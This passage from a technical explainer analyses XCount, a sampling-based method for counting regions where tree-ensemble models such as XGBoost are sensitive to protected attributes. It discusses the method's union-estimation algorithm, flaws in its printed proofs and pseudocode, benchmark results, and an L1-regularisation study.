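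The BDD also has to exclude impossible codes for the non-protected features, such as an income below 300 but not below 600. Naik and colleagues apply this ordering constraint to the pruned diagrams in their worked example, although the printed listing omits it. The constraint has to cover every non-protected threshold in the ensemble, including those that the remaining trees never test. If income has 40 thresholds and none of the six relevant trees uses it, its 41 intervals still multiply the number of regions by 41. Without the constraint, its 40 free variables would multiply the count by 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion.

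(Unlike in ExactCount, giving impossible codes a score of 0 is safe here. Both settings are valid, and they share the same code for the other features, so an impossible code would get 0 twice and the difference would be 0.)

### Drawing solutions from a BDD

To count a BDD's solutions, the program computes the share of assignments that lead from each node to 1. It can also use these shares to draw solutions at random, all with equal probability. It starts at the top node and chooses each branch with a probability proportional to the share of the node below.

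Take the formula "income OR savings", which has three solutions. If "income" is true, the formula is already true, so that branch has a share of 1. If "income" is false, "savings" must be true, so that branch has a share of one half. The program therefore sets "income" to true with probability

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3

It then sets "savings" by flipping a coin, because the path ended without testing it. With the remaining probability of 1/3, "income" is false and "savings" has to be true, so each of the three solutions comes up a third of the time.

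Every draw from the BDD gives a violation, so no draws are wasted, however rare violations are. The main computational work is building the BDD.

A solution of the BDD specifies only the non-protected features. Adding either of the pair's two settings gives a complete region, and both regions are violating because each is the other's partner. In the two-tree example, the single solution gives the regions with scores 70 and −15.

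### Where the subproblems overlap

Naik and colleagues trace the algorithm on their small diabetes regression model, which has three trees of depth 2. The protected feature's three thresholds (0.005, 0.009 and 0.073) give four settings, and the trees also test two other features. At d = 1, the four settings form three neighbouring pairs, and taking each pair in both orders gives six subproblems.

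At G = 0.1, only three of the six BDDs have any solutions:

| Higher-scoring setting | Lower-scoring setting |
| --- | --- |
| from 0.005 to 0.009 | up to 0.005 |
| from 0.009 to 0.073 | from 0.005 to 0.009 |
| above 0.073 | from 0.009 to 0.073 |

In all three, the higher feature value gets the higher score, so moving up one interval can raise the model's output by more than 0.1 but never lowers it by that much.

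The first two rows both include the interval from 0.005 to 0.009. For some values of the other features, the output may jump by more than 0.1 at both ends of this interval. The region between the two jumps then belongs to both subproblems but should be counted only once.

Naik and colleagues stop before the final count, but its form is simple. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the numbers of solutions of the three BDDs, in the order of the table. Let n₁₂ be the number of solutions that the first two have in common, and n₂₃ the number that the last two have in common. Then

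C = 2(n₁ + n₂ + n₃) − n₁₂ − n₂₃

If three BDDs have 4, 5 and 3 solutions, and the first two share two solutions while the last two share one, the count would be 24 − 3 = 21.

An exact total is possible for larger models too. For each setting, a program could join all the BDDs that involve it with OR, count the solutions, and add up the results. Regions with different settings are always distinct, so the total counts nothing twice. But joining two BDDs can produce one with as many nodes as the product of their sizes. This may be manageable with five partners per setting, but it probably isn't with 609.

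### A capped sample of the union

XCount combines the counts without joining the BDDs. It uses the method from *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty, 2026), which handles sets that arrive one after another. The method only needs to find each set's size, draw a random member from it, and check whether a given item belongs to it. A BDD supports all three operations, and checking a region only requires following one path.

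XCount keeps a store of regions and a sampling rate p, which starts at 1. For each new subproblem, it does the following:

1. It deletes every stored region that belongs to the new set.
2. It decides at random how many regions to draw from the new set, so that the average is p times the size of the set.
3. If the store would reach its cap, it discards each stored region with probability one half, reduces the planned number of draws in the same way, and halves p. It repeats this until everything fits.
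4. It draws the regions from the BDD and adds them to the store.

After the last subproblem, the estimate is the number of stored regions divided by p.

The deletion in step 1 prevents double counting. Suppose set A has 600 members, set B has 500, and 200 belong to both, so the union has 900. With p = 1/2, the store holds about 300 members after A. About 100 of them also belong to B, and deleting those leaves about 200. The draw from B then adds about 250, for a total of about 450. Dividing by p gives an estimate of about 900.

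Without the deletion, the store would hold about 300 + 250 = 550 entries and the estimate would be 1,100. Removing duplicates from the store wouldn't fix this, because a region in both sets would get two chances of selection and end up in the store with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. The estimate would then be about 1,000. With the deletion, only the last set that contains a region determines whether the region is in the store.

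The cap depends on ε and δ. At ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 6,577 regions, whether there are 2,786 subproblems or 371,490. Suppose a model has 1,000,000 violating regions. At a rate of 1/128, the store would have to hold about 7,800 of them, which is more than the cap allows, so the rate falls to 1/256 and the store holds about 3,900. If it holds 3,950, the estimate is 3,950 × 256 = 1,011,200. The standard deviation of such an estimate is about 1.6%.

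XCount gets this from a single pass, whereas ApproxMC needs 21 rounds at the same settings. One pass is enough because XCount draws regions independently, which makes large errors much rarer than with ApproxMC's parity constraints, under which the solutions are only pairwise independent.

The program can also discard each BDD right after sampling from it, but it has to check the whole store against every new BDD. This takes at most about 18 million checks for 2,786 subproblems and about 2.4 billion for 371,490.

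### A missing factor of two

The printed listing contains an error that would halve every estimate. It sets t to the number of solutions of the BDD, draws p × t samples on average, and gives each sample one of the two settings at random. But t solutions correspond to 2t regions, as Naik and colleagues point out in the diabetes example. Each region is therefore stored at a rate of p/2, while the final step divides by p.

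In the two-tree example, t is 1, so the listing gives an average of 1 when the true count is 2. Overlap doesn't change this factor of two, because the rate is p/2 in whichever set comes last. A model with 1.2% violating regions would appear to have 0.6% and could pass a 1% limit.

Drawing 2 × p × t samples on average fixes the problem. The published proof already relies on this sample count, since it uses the full set of regions in each subproblem.

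The error may be in the paper but not in the program. Naik and colleagues report that XCount's estimates agree closely with Ganak's exact counts, which suggests that the program does double t. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because if the formula they gave Ganak tested for a gap in only one direction, as the ExactCount pseudocode does, Ganak would also return half the true count whenever each violating region has exactly one partner.

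Running the released program, *Code for "Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles"*, on a modified two-tree model would settle the question. The modified model would have a third feature with 999 thresholds that barely affect the score, making the true count 2 × 1,000 = 2,000. A correct program should return a number close to 2,000, and one with the slip should return a number close to 1,000.

### From Karp and Luby to pepin

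The merging problem is much older than XCount. It also arises when counting the solutions of a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of alternatives joined by OR. The formula's model count is the size of the union of the alternatives' solution sets. Richard Karp and Michael Luby found the first efficient way to estimate this count in 1983.

Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026), in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting*, explain the idea behind their method. The program picks a set with probability proportional to its size, draws a random member, and counts the number L of sets that contain it. The size of the union is then

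sum of the set sizes × average of 1/L

The sizes of sets A and B above add up to 1,100. A draw lands in the overlap with probability 400/1,100, because each of the 200 shared members can be drawn from either set. L is 2 for those draws and 1 for the rest, so the average of 1/L is 700/1,100 + 1/2 × 400/1,100 = 900/1,100. Multiplying this by 1,100 gives 900, the size of the union.

This approach needs all the sets to be available, because an element drawn from one may belong to any of the others. Meel and colleagues removed that requirement in 2021 by storing a sample and deleting from it. In 2026 they published a revised version that fixes errors in the proofs, along with a formal version of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The geometric version of their problem is to measure the volume covered by overlapping boxes, and BoxQTE has to solve a small problem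 of this kind whenever a box has several partners.

The original algorithm was too slow in practice. *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter* (Soos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that a direct implementation could handle only a few hundred variables. The slowest step was deciding how many members of a set to draw. If each member enters the sample with probability p, this number follows a binomial distribution, which takes very long to sample from when the set has around 2¹⁰⁰ members.

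Their program, pepin, instead draws the number from a Poisson distribution and then draws that many members with replacement, so the same member can enter the store more than once. Each member has p copies in the store on average, and the numbers of copies of different members are independent. Discarding each copy with probability one half gives the same distribution as sampling at half the rate, so step 3 still works. The program's code page, meelgroup's *Pepin*, describes the task as approximating the total volume of boxes that may intersect.

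XCount takes its Poisson draws from pepin. The store is therefore a random sample even while p is still 1, with some regions missing and others appearing twice. The binomial version would hold every region exactly once at that rate. The Lean proofs cover the binomial version, so they don't apply to XCount directly.

Soos and colleagues sped up pepin further by delaying part of the sampling. Drawing samples took over 99% of the running time in many cases, and pepin later deleted almost all of them. Pepin therefore assigns values only to the variables that an alternative mentions and leaves the rest open until a later check needs them. XCount's printed procedure assigns every threshold variable at once, so the same change may speed it up too.

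At loose settings (ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.36), pepin finished all 900 test formulas within 500 seconds each, while the best older program finished 690. At tighter settings the ranking changes. Burkhardt and colleagues used ε = δ = 0.05 on formulas with equal numbers of variables and alternatives:

| Variables | pepin | Karp, Luby and Madras (1989) | Burkhardt and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
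| 1,000 | 288 s | 4 s | 0.1 s |
| 10,000 | 5,579 s | 245 s | 1.2 s |
| 100,000 | unfinished after a day | 19,836 s | 12.1 s |

The new method returns to counting the sets that contain each draw, but it often stops before checking them all. It also checks the sets in the same order every time, which makes better use of memory. Pepin has to keep all its samples in memory at once, and their number grows with 1/ε².

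A method of this kind could suit XCount well at d = 1. For a violating region, L is the number of partners that differ enough in score, and the program can find it by running the model on each possible partner. With age, sex and race protected, L is at most 5, so 1/L lies between 0.2 and 1. By the usual normal approximation, a few hundred draws would then be enough to get within 10% of the true count with 90% confidence. The program would have to keep all the BDDs or build some of them twice. The time saved would depend on how long XCount spends on merging compared with building BDDs.

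Burkhardt and colleagues also tested whether the programs met their guarantees on formulas with 4 to 32 variables. All did except pepin, which fell short of its guaranteed confidence on some of the smaller formulas. Burkhardt and colleagues add that pepin's published error bounds may be wrong. XCount uses the same merging step as pepin, and Naik and colleagues adapted their proof from pepin's.

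## What does the (ε, δ) guarantee promise, and where does it need care?

XCount's theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate Ĉ satisfies

(1 − ε) × C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε) × C

where C is the true number of violating regions. For large counts this holds, and the estimates are usually much more accurate than the theorem requires. For small counts, the algorithm as printed doesn't meet the guarantee. If a model has ten violating regions and the user sets ε = δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 10% of the truth in only about 36% of runs.

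### Why the estimate is usually close

The proof relies on the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when they occur independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a Poisson number with mean 2,500 has a standard deviation of 50, or 2% of the mean. The relative error shrinks as the mean grows.

Naik and colleagues begin with the size of the store, XCount's random sample of violating regions. The number of copies of each region in the store is drawn independently from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sampling rate p. The store's size therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean p × C, where C is the number of violating regions, and dividing the size by p gives an estimate of C that is right on average.

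(The appendix justifies this by adding up the draws from every subproblem that contains a region. For a region in two subproblems, that would give a mean of 2p. The mean is p only because XCount deletes the earlier copies, which the appendix leaves out at this point.)

Next comes a standard limit on how far a Poisson number with mean λ strays from its mean:

probability of an error of ελ or more ≤ 2e^(−ε²λ/3)

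For 1,000,000 violating regions and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Sampling rate | Average store size | Chance of a 10% error, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/128 | 7,813 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1/256 | 3,906 | 4 in a million |
| 1/512 | 1,953 | 3 in 1,000 |

The estimate is therefore good unless the rate falls so low that the store is nearly empty. Naik and colleagues treat a rate as too low if the store would hold less than a quarter of the cap on average. XCount halves the rate only when the store would otherwise reach its cap, so for the rate to fall that low, the store would first have to reach the cap at a rate where its average size is less than half the cap. For each subproblem, this happens with probability at most e^(−cap/6), which is e^(−1,096) at ε = δ = 0.1.

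XCount chooses the sampling rate based on the store, so the final store isn't a sample taken at a rate fixed in advance. The proof handles this by considering a store for every rate and adding up the failure probabilities for all the rates that aren't too low. If none of these stores is off by more than ε, it doesn't matter which one the run ends with.

### What determines the cap

For m subproblems, the cap is the larger of two numbers:

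12 × ln(24/δ) / ε² and 6 × (ln(6/δ) + ln m)

The left term keeps the error within ε, and the right term keeps the rate from falling too far. At ε = δ = 0.1, the left term gives the earlier cap of about 6,577. The right term is only about 72 for 2,786 subproblems and about 102 for 371,490, so it has no effect here and matters only when ε is very loose.

Extra confidence is cheap, while extra precision is expensive:

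| ε | δ | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6,577 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 12,103 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 26,307 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 164,419 |

The earlier run with 1,000,000 violating regions ended at a rate of 1/256, with a standard error of 1.6%. An error of 10% would be more than six standard errors, which happens less than once in a billion runs, although the theorem's bound is one in ten. For any count above the cap, the store usually ends up at least half full, which keeps the standard error below about 1.8%.

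By the usual normal approximation, about 270 stored regions would be enough for a 10% error at 90% confidence. A cap of about 540, a twelfth of the theorem's cap, would therefore be enough for large counts.

### A loose step that does no harm

One line of the proof doesn't follow as printed. Naik and colleagues want the failure probabilities of all the acceptable rates to add up to at most δ/6. They replace each probability with its largest possible value, δ/12, and multiply by the number of rates. The result is at most δ/6 only if there are one or two rates, but 1,000,000 violating regions allow ten. A billion allow twenty, which makes the bound larger than δ.

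The conclusion is still correct because the failure probabilities shrink extremely fast. Doubling the sampling rate doubles the average store size, which roughly squares the failure probability, as the table of sampling rates shows. In their proof for pepin, Soos and colleagues add up the shrinking terms and get a total below δ/6, however many rates there are. Using the same step in XCount's proof fixes the problem without changing the algorithm.

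### Small counts

The proof covers only counts of at least a quarter of the cap, or about 1,644 regions at ε = δ = 0.1. For a smaller count, even a rate of 1 is "too low" by the proof's definition, so the argument would require the store to have reached the cap at a rate of 2, which is impossible.

For many of these counts the theorem is actually false. As long as the rate stays at 1, XCount draws a Poisson number of regions from each subproblem instead of taking all of them, and its estimate is simply a Poisson number with mean C. The results at ε = 0.1 are:

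| True count | Estimates within 10% | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 27% |
| 8 | 8 | 14% |
| 10 | 9 to 11 | 36% |
| 100 | 90 to 110 | 71% |
| 300 | 270 to 330 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 900 to 1,100 | over 99% |

The probability reaches the required 90% at a count of around 270. For counts from there up to 1,644, the guarantee is true, but the printed proof doesn't establish it.

The estimate can also be zero when violations exist. Violating regions come in pairs, so a positive count is at least 2. When the count is 2, as in the two-tree example, XCount returns 0 in 13.5% of runs, which exceeds δ.

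This gap matters little when the question is whether violations exceed a limit of 1% of all regions. A count below 270 can be close to that limit only if the model has fewer than about 27,000 regions, and a program could then run the model on every one. The gap is more serious for a developer who wants to know whether retraining has removed the last few violations from a model with billions of regions. A solver that searches for a single violation is safer for that question.

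The program can fix this by listing small sets exactly. For example, it could keep a plain list of distinct violating regions alongside the random store. If the list never exceeds a quarter of the cap, its length is the exact count. If it does, the program discards the list and uses the store, and the count is then large enough for the proof to apply. The choice between the two involves no randomness, so it uses none of δ.

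### How the gap got in

Pepin originally listed the solutions in small sets. In the 2023 version, Soos and colleagues instead use a binomial distribution to choose how many different solutions to collect from a small set, and the program keeps drawing until it has that many. At a sampling rate of 1, this number is always the size of the whole set. A set of ten solutions therefore contributes exactly ten, except with a small probability of failure, which their proof accounts for.

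XCount follows the 2024 version, in which Soos and colleagues switched to Poisson draws throughout. This simplified the algorithm and cut the average time on their test formulas from 2.28 to 2.16 seconds. The formulas had at least 100 variables and usually an enormous number of solutions, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a problem with small counts. The new proof also treats a rate of 1 inconsistently. It starts with a store that contains the whole first set, but the algorithm takes a Poisson sample of that set.

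The switch may explain why pepin missed its guaranteed confidence in the tests by Burkhardt and colleagues. With δ = 0.05 and ε between 0.005 and 0.1, the shortfall on small formulas seemed to depend on formula size and ε. Poisson draws at a rate of 1 would produce this pattern. With these draws, a formula needs about 384 solutions to reach 95% confidence at ε = 0.1 and about 154,000 at ε = 0.005, but a formula with eight variables has at most 256. Burkhardt and colleagues don't name a cause, so this explanation is only plausible.

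On Pepin's code page, meelgroup responds to the criticism of its speed but not to the missed confidence. The page also has a slightly odd example, in which a formula with 327,680 solutions gets an estimate of 348,672. That is 6.4% too high, which is within the 15% that the user allowed. But with the published cap, the store should hold about 2,560 samples, and an error this large should occur in roughly one run in a thousand. It could be bad luck, or the program may have kept fewer samples than the theorem requires.

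The two-tree model is an easy test of XCount's released program, *Code for "Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles"*. In 100 runs with different random seeds, a program that lists small sets would return 2 every time, while one that uses Poisson draws with the correct mean would return 0 about 13 or 14 times.

The counter that Burkhardt and colleagues developed avoids the problem altogether. It makes each draw in the same way as Karp and Luby's method, and the trial succeeds with probability 1/L, where L is again the number of sets that contain the drawn member. It stops after a fixed number of successes, which their formula puts at 607 for ε = δ = 0.1. The estimate is

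sum of the set sizes × successes / trials

The set sizes are exact, so only the overlap correction is random, and the relative error stays within ε however small the count is. In the two-tree example, each region belongs to only one subproblem, so every trial succeeds and the estimate is exactly 2. Burkhardt and colleagues prove their result for DNF formulas, but the accuracy argument works for any sets that allow these operations, including XCount's.

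### Testing a model against a limit

Naik and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a hypothetical regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. For XCount, this limit has to mean 1% of the regions. The total number of regions is known exactly, so the estimated share has the same relative error as the estimated count.

If the estimate is within 10% of the truth, the true share lies between the estimate divided by 1.1 and the estimate divided by 0.9. This gives a simple rule at ε = 0.1:

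- Accept the model if the estimate is at most 0.9%.
- Reject it if the estimate is above 1.1%.
- Otherwise, the result is undecided.

Suppose a model has ten billion regions, so the limit is 100 million. An estimate of 84 million means the true count is at most about 93 million, so the model passes. An estimate of 120 million means the true count is at least 109 million, so it fails. With an estimate of 104 million, the true count could be anywhere from about 95 to 116 million, so the model could pass or fail.

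Naik and colleagues describe acceptance and rejection but not the undecided case, which a real rule would have to settle. An undecided result counts as a failure if the lender must prove that its model complies, and as a pass if the regulator must prove a breach.

A smaller ε narrows the undecided range. At ε = 0.02 it runs from 0.98% to 1.02%, but the store needs 25 times the capacity. It's cheaper to look at how many regions the store actually holds. With 3,900 regions, a 95% interval is about 3.1% either way, so an estimate of 0.95% puts the true share between about 0.92% and 0.98%. This relies on the normal approximation instead of the theorem, but with so many samples the approximation is very good. (A limit of 1% is also high enough for plain sampling to test.)

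No setting is certain to resolve a model whose true share is exactly 1%.

### What δ covers

The probability δ refers only to the random choices inside the algorithm, since the ensemble, the protected attributes, d and G are fixed. If a user ran XCount many times on the same problem with fresh random numbers, at most a fraction δ of the estimates should fall outside the range. Setting δ = 0.1 doesn't mean the model has a 90% chance of being fair.

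The failure probability δ also doesn't cover rounding error, because XCount estimates the count for the model with rounded leaf values. If rounding moves many score gaps across G, the original model's count may differ from the rounded model's by more than 10%, and every run will be wrong in the same direction. Lowering δ makes the estimate more reliable only for the rounded model.

The choice of d and G can matter far more than ε. For models of the Adult data, Naik and colleagues use G = 2 in their main experiments and G = 0.5 in a case study on regularisation, the penalty on complexity during training. Near 50%, a gap of 0.5 moves a probability only from 44% to 56%, while a gap of 2 moves it from 27% to 73%. The guarantee is equally valid for the counts at both values of G, but it doesn't establish which count better measures unfairness.

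The training data are another source of uncertainty. A lender that retrains its model on next year's applicants gets different trees and thresholds, and the old estimate doesn't apply to them. To learn how a training method behaves, one has to train several models and measure how much their counts vary.

### Many attributes, many models

The guarantee applies to one count at a time. If an auditor makes k counts, the probability that at least one is out of range can be as high as k × δ, so ten counts at δ = 0.1 have no joint guarantee. To be 90% sure that all k counts are within range, the auditor can set δ to 0.1/k for each. This works even if the counts are not independent or the auditor decides afterwards which ones to report.

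The regularisation study has 78 combinations of tree depth, number of trees and tested feature, each at four penalty strengths, giving up to 312 counts. At δ = 0.1, the theorem would allow about 31 of them to be out of range. Covering all 312 with 90% confidence requires δ = 0.00032, which raises the cap from 6,577 to about 13,500.

The guarantee is weaker for comparing two models than for measuring one. The study divides the count for a regularised model by the count for the same model without regularisation. If each count is within 10% of its true value, the ratio can still be anywhere from 18% too low to 22% too high, and the confidence for the pair falls to 80%. At ε = 0.05, the ratio is within about 11%. For large counts, XCount's actual error is much smaller than these bounds, with a standard error of about 2% for the ratio.

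Reruns count as extra tests too. If a lender runs XCount 100 times on a model with 1,000,000 violating regions and reports the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be only about 4% too low. If the model has ten violating regions and the estimates follow a Poisson distribution, the lowest of 100 would typically be 3.

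## How fast and accurate is approximate counting in experiments?

In tests by Naik and colleagues, XCount finished 49% of its counts within half an hour each, compared with 23% for the best general-purpose model counter. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. Much of XCount's speed doesn't depend on approximation, since in a smaller test, a version that merges the subproblems exactly finished 84% as many counts as the full program.

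### The benchmark

The team trained 40 models on each of ten datasets. The models had 10 to 100 trees, with depths of 3 to 6. The team picked eight features at random from each model and counted the violating regions for each feature. A few small models used fewer than eight features, so there were 3,194 counts instead of 3,200.

Every count used d = 1 and ε = δ = 0.1. The gap G was 2, except for the Higgs and Supersymmetry data, where it was 0.05. Each run had a limit of 1,800 seconds and 4 GB of memory.

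| Dataset | What it describes | Thresholds, smallest to largest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | people in a census | 18 to 712 |
| Diabetes | patients | 41 to 1,176 |
| Wine-quality | wines | 41 to 998 |
| Webspam | web pages | 36 to 1,156 |
| Covtype | patches of forest | 36 to 1,301 |
| Protein structure | proteins | 49 to 1,696 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pictures of clothing | 51 to 2,513 |
| Higgs | particle collisions | 70 to 2,559 |
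| Supersymmetry | particle collisions | 67 to 2,561 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 58 to 4,597 |

Only Adult and Diabetes describe people, so the "protected" feature was usually something like a pixel or the acidity of a wine. If each of Adult's 14 features was equally likely to come up, about 68 of its 316 counts concerned sex, race or age. That is 2% of the benchmark. (Zhao and colleagues tested BoxQTE on sex, race and age in five datasets about people.)

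XCount doesn't use the meaning of a feature, so its running times on pixels are also informative about protected attributes. But these attributes can differ from pixels in ways that affect running time. Sex has one threshold, which gives two subproblems, but every tree that tests sex is included in the sum for both. An age feature with 60 thresholds gives 120 subproblems, and each may involve only a few trees. It isn't obvious which attribute takes less time, and the published totals don't separate the two cases.

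The benchmark also has no problems with two protected attributes or with d above 1. Either change can multiply the number of subproblems, and XCount's performance on such problems is unknown.

### How many counts finished

Naik and colleagues compared XCount with the exact counter Ganak and the approximate counter ApproxMC, both run on the same CNF formulas, and with their own exact method, which represents the whole ensemble as a single ADD.

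| Method | Finished | Share | PAR-2 | Average time when finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% | 1,937 s | 179 s |
| Ganak | 721 | 23% | 2,901 s | 505 s |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 18% | 3,005 s | 320 s |
| Single ADD | 153 | 5% | 3,428 s | 19 s |

PAR-2 is the average running time when each unfinished run is counted as 3,600 seconds, twice the time limit. The last column is calculated from the others. For XCount, multiplying PAR-2 by 3,194 runs gives about 6.19 million seconds, of which the 1,642 unfinished runs account for 5.91 million. Dividing the remaining 277,000 seconds by the 1,552 finished runs gives an average of 179 seconds.

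XCount finished 2.15 times as many counts as Ganak, and its PAR-2 score was 33% lower. The paper's introduction describes XCount as outperforming the other approaches by an order of magnitude, but for the number of finished counts, this is true only against the single ADD.

PAR-2 could hardly have shown a tenfold speed-up, because unfinished runs make up most of it. Even if XCount had finished its successful counts instantly, its PAR-2 would have been 1,851 seconds. These totals don't establish that XCount is ten times as fast as Ganak on the counts that both can finish, though it may well be.

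ApproxMC finished fewer counts than Ganak, even though Ganak counts exactly, which is a harder problem. This may be partly because ε was set to 0.1, which is demanding. At ε = 0.8, ApproxMC has to find far fewer solutions in each round, so it would probably finish more counts, but with much less precision.

The single ADD averaged 19 seconds on the runs it finished, which suggests that its other runs mostly ran out of memory, not time. XCount's finished runs averaged 179 seconds, also far below the limit, so at least four fifths of them must have taken less than 15 minutes. Few of the failed runs would therefore be likely to finish if the time limit were doubled.

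All these figures come from the team that built XCount, and no one else seems to have replicated them yet. The team released its program in April 2026 as *Code for "Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles"*, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### How accurate the estimates were

At δ = 0.1, the theorem allows up to 10% of estimates to miss the range, and only about 1% of those checked did. Naik and colleagues could check an estimate only if Ganak finished the same count, so they could check at most 721 of XCount's 1,552 results, less than half.

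The unchecked results are probably those from larger models. This is less of a concern because XCount's sampling error depends on the number of violating regions, not on model size, and larger counts are, if anything, more reliable.

A programming error could still appear only in large models. The largest MNIST model has 4,597 thresholds, and if they were spread evenly over 500 pixels, they would create more than 10⁵⁰⁰ regions. Ordinary floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁰⁸, so a program needs special arithmetic for counts this large.

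About seven of the 721 checks (1%) were misses, which sampling error can't plausibly explain if the counts were large. Small counts are a more likely cause, since the printed algorithm's Poisson draws fall outside the 10% range in 29% of runs when the true count is 100 and in 64% when it is 10.

If so, the checked results can have included only a few dozen small positive counts, and the rest must have been large or exactly zero. Zero is easy to get right, because the store stays empty and the estimate is 0 when no subproblem has a solution. A model with small leaf values may have no jump above G = 2 at any threshold of the tested feature, so its count would be zero. A high share of zeros would make the 99% less impressive, so it would help to see the errors separately for zero, small and large counts.

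### Larger models and smaller gaps

XCount finishes fewer than half of its runs on models with more than 400 thresholds. The largest model for each of the ten datasets has well over 400.

Ensembles of deep trees can reach 400 tests with few trees. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests, so reaching 400 takes at least 58 trees. A tree of depth 6, XGBoost's default depth, can have 63 tests, so seven trees can be enough. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (Ki and Guntuboyina, 2026) gives several hundred to a few thousand as the usual limit on the number of trees, while the benchmark has at most 100 trees per ensemble. It is possible to search for a single violation in much larger models, such as the ensembles of 800 trees that Varshney and colleagues checked.

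Counting may be easier on data about people than on the benchmark average. In a separate test on 40 Adult models, XCount finished 345 of 509 counts, or 68%. Many of Adult's columns have few distinct values, so different trees have to reuse the same thresholds. A hundred trees of depth 6 can contain up to 6,300 tests, but no Adult model in the benchmark had more than 712 distinct thresholds.

A developer can also limit the number of thresholds before training. By default, XGBoost sorts each continuous feature into at most 256 bins and splits only between bins. With 16 bins, a model with 14 features would have at most 210 thresholds, however many trees it had. According to XGBoost's documentation, more bins give better splits, so using fewer may reduce accuracy somewhat. Limiting thresholds could still be worthwhile for a lender that expects an audit, but the XCount experiments didn't test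 it.

XCount was also slower with a smaller gap G when the team repeated the 509 Adult counts with G set to 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. They attribute this to more regions qualifying as the gap shrinks, until nearly all of them do.

The extra time must come after XCount adds up the trees' differences, because it applies G only after that step and the summed diagram is the same for every gap. The gap affects only the later work, which includes drawing regions from the BDD and checking the store against later subproblems. At G = 20 there may be no regions to draw. For anyone who considers a gap of 0.5 important, runs are therefore likely to be slower than the main benchmark suggests.

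### What the approximation adds

The same 509 Adult counts also show which parts of XCount matter most. Naik and colleagues switched off one part at a time:

| Version | Finished (of 509) | PAR-2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full XCount | 345 | 1,304 s |
| Exact merging instead of a random sample | 289 | 1,635 s |
| Adding all trees before subtracting | 197 | 2,275 s |
| One diagram for the whole problem | 68 | 3,122 s |
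| Splitting, with Ganak for each subproblem | 33 | 3,408 s |

The full program finished 277 more counts than the single diagram. The version with exact merging and no approximation finished 221 more than the single diagram, so random sampling added the other 56, about a fifth of the gain.

Subtracting tree by tree made a larger difference. Without it, XCount finished 197 counts instead of 345, because the program had to add up even the trees that never test the relevant threshold. The single-diagram method could also subtract tree by tree, but the experiments didn't include that combination. Nor did they include splitting without the other two improvements, so its separate contribution is uncertain.

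The general-purpose approach still performed poorly after splitting. Only 33 runs finished when Ganak solved each subproblem, even without counting the time needed to merge the results. The small problems are easy for decision diagrams in particular, because fixing the protected attribute removes most of the trees from the sum.

For a single protected attribute at d = 1, exact merging is worth trying first because its answer has no ε or δ and small counts cause no trouble. If it runs out of time or memory, the user can use the random sample instead.

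But this test also gives approximation little chance to help, because each interval has at most two neighbours. Exact merging never has to join more than four BDDs for one interval (two neighbours, with a gap in either direction). With age, sex and race protected and no limit on d, each setting has 609 partners, so exact merging could have to join more than 1,200 BDDs. The random sample only needs another pass over its store for each one. Approximate merging may be essential there, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

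### Does regularisation lower the count?

Naik and colleagues also used XCount to study L1 regularisation, a training penalty proportional to the absolute sizes of the leaf values. They hypothesised that a stronger penalty produces simpler trees, less overfitting (fitting noise in the training data) and therefore fewer violating regions.

The experiment used 24 models trained on the Adult data, with 20, 30 or 40 trees of depth 3 or 4 and a penalty strength α of 0, 1, 5 or 10. It tested 13 features, every one except native country. For each feature, the count at a given α was divided by the count for the matching model at α = 0, leaving out cases where the unpenalised model had no violating regions. G was 0.5, and all four models in a comparison shared one grid of thresholds.

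The counts tended to fall as α rose, while predictive performance barely changed. For 40 trees of depth 4, accuracy was 0.859 at all four values of α. The AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.872 at the three lower values and 0.871 at α = 10.

The fall is probably real, since XCount's sampling error is too small to produce a consistent trend. But the evidence is narrow, because all 78 combinations of model and feature come from only six sets of four models trained on one dataset.

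It is less clear that simpler trees caused the fall. XGBoost's documentation describes α as a penalty on weights, meaning the leaf values, and Ki and Guntuboyina likewise describe the L1 penalty as constraining the size of the leaf values. A different setting, γ, directly controls how much a new split must improve the model. If α shrinks the leaf values, the gaps between scores shrink too, and fewer of them exceed a fixed G.

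The size of this effect follows from XGBoost's objective. Add up the prediction errors of everyone in a leaf, counting an error as the true outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability p, and let g be the absolute value of this sum. Let h be the sum of p(1 − p). The size of the leaf value, before XGBoost multiplies it by the learning rate, is then

(g − α) / (h + λ)

or zero if α is at least g. Here λ is the strength of a second penalty, on squared leaf values, which is 1 by default.

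Take the first tree of a model that starts by giving everyone a probability of 50%. Suppose 100 people reach a leaf, of whom 80 are high earners, and 20 people reach another leaf, of whom 16 are high earners:

| α | Leaf with 100 people | Leaf with 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0 |

Every row has the same splits but different leaf values. The penalty shrinks the values of small leaves most, and deeper trees tend to have more small leaves. Later trees can offset some of this shrinkage because they train on the remaining errors. XGBoost also uses α when evaluating splits, so a strong penalty can reduce the number of splits. Smaller leaf values and fewer splits probably occur together, and the published counts can't separate the two effects.

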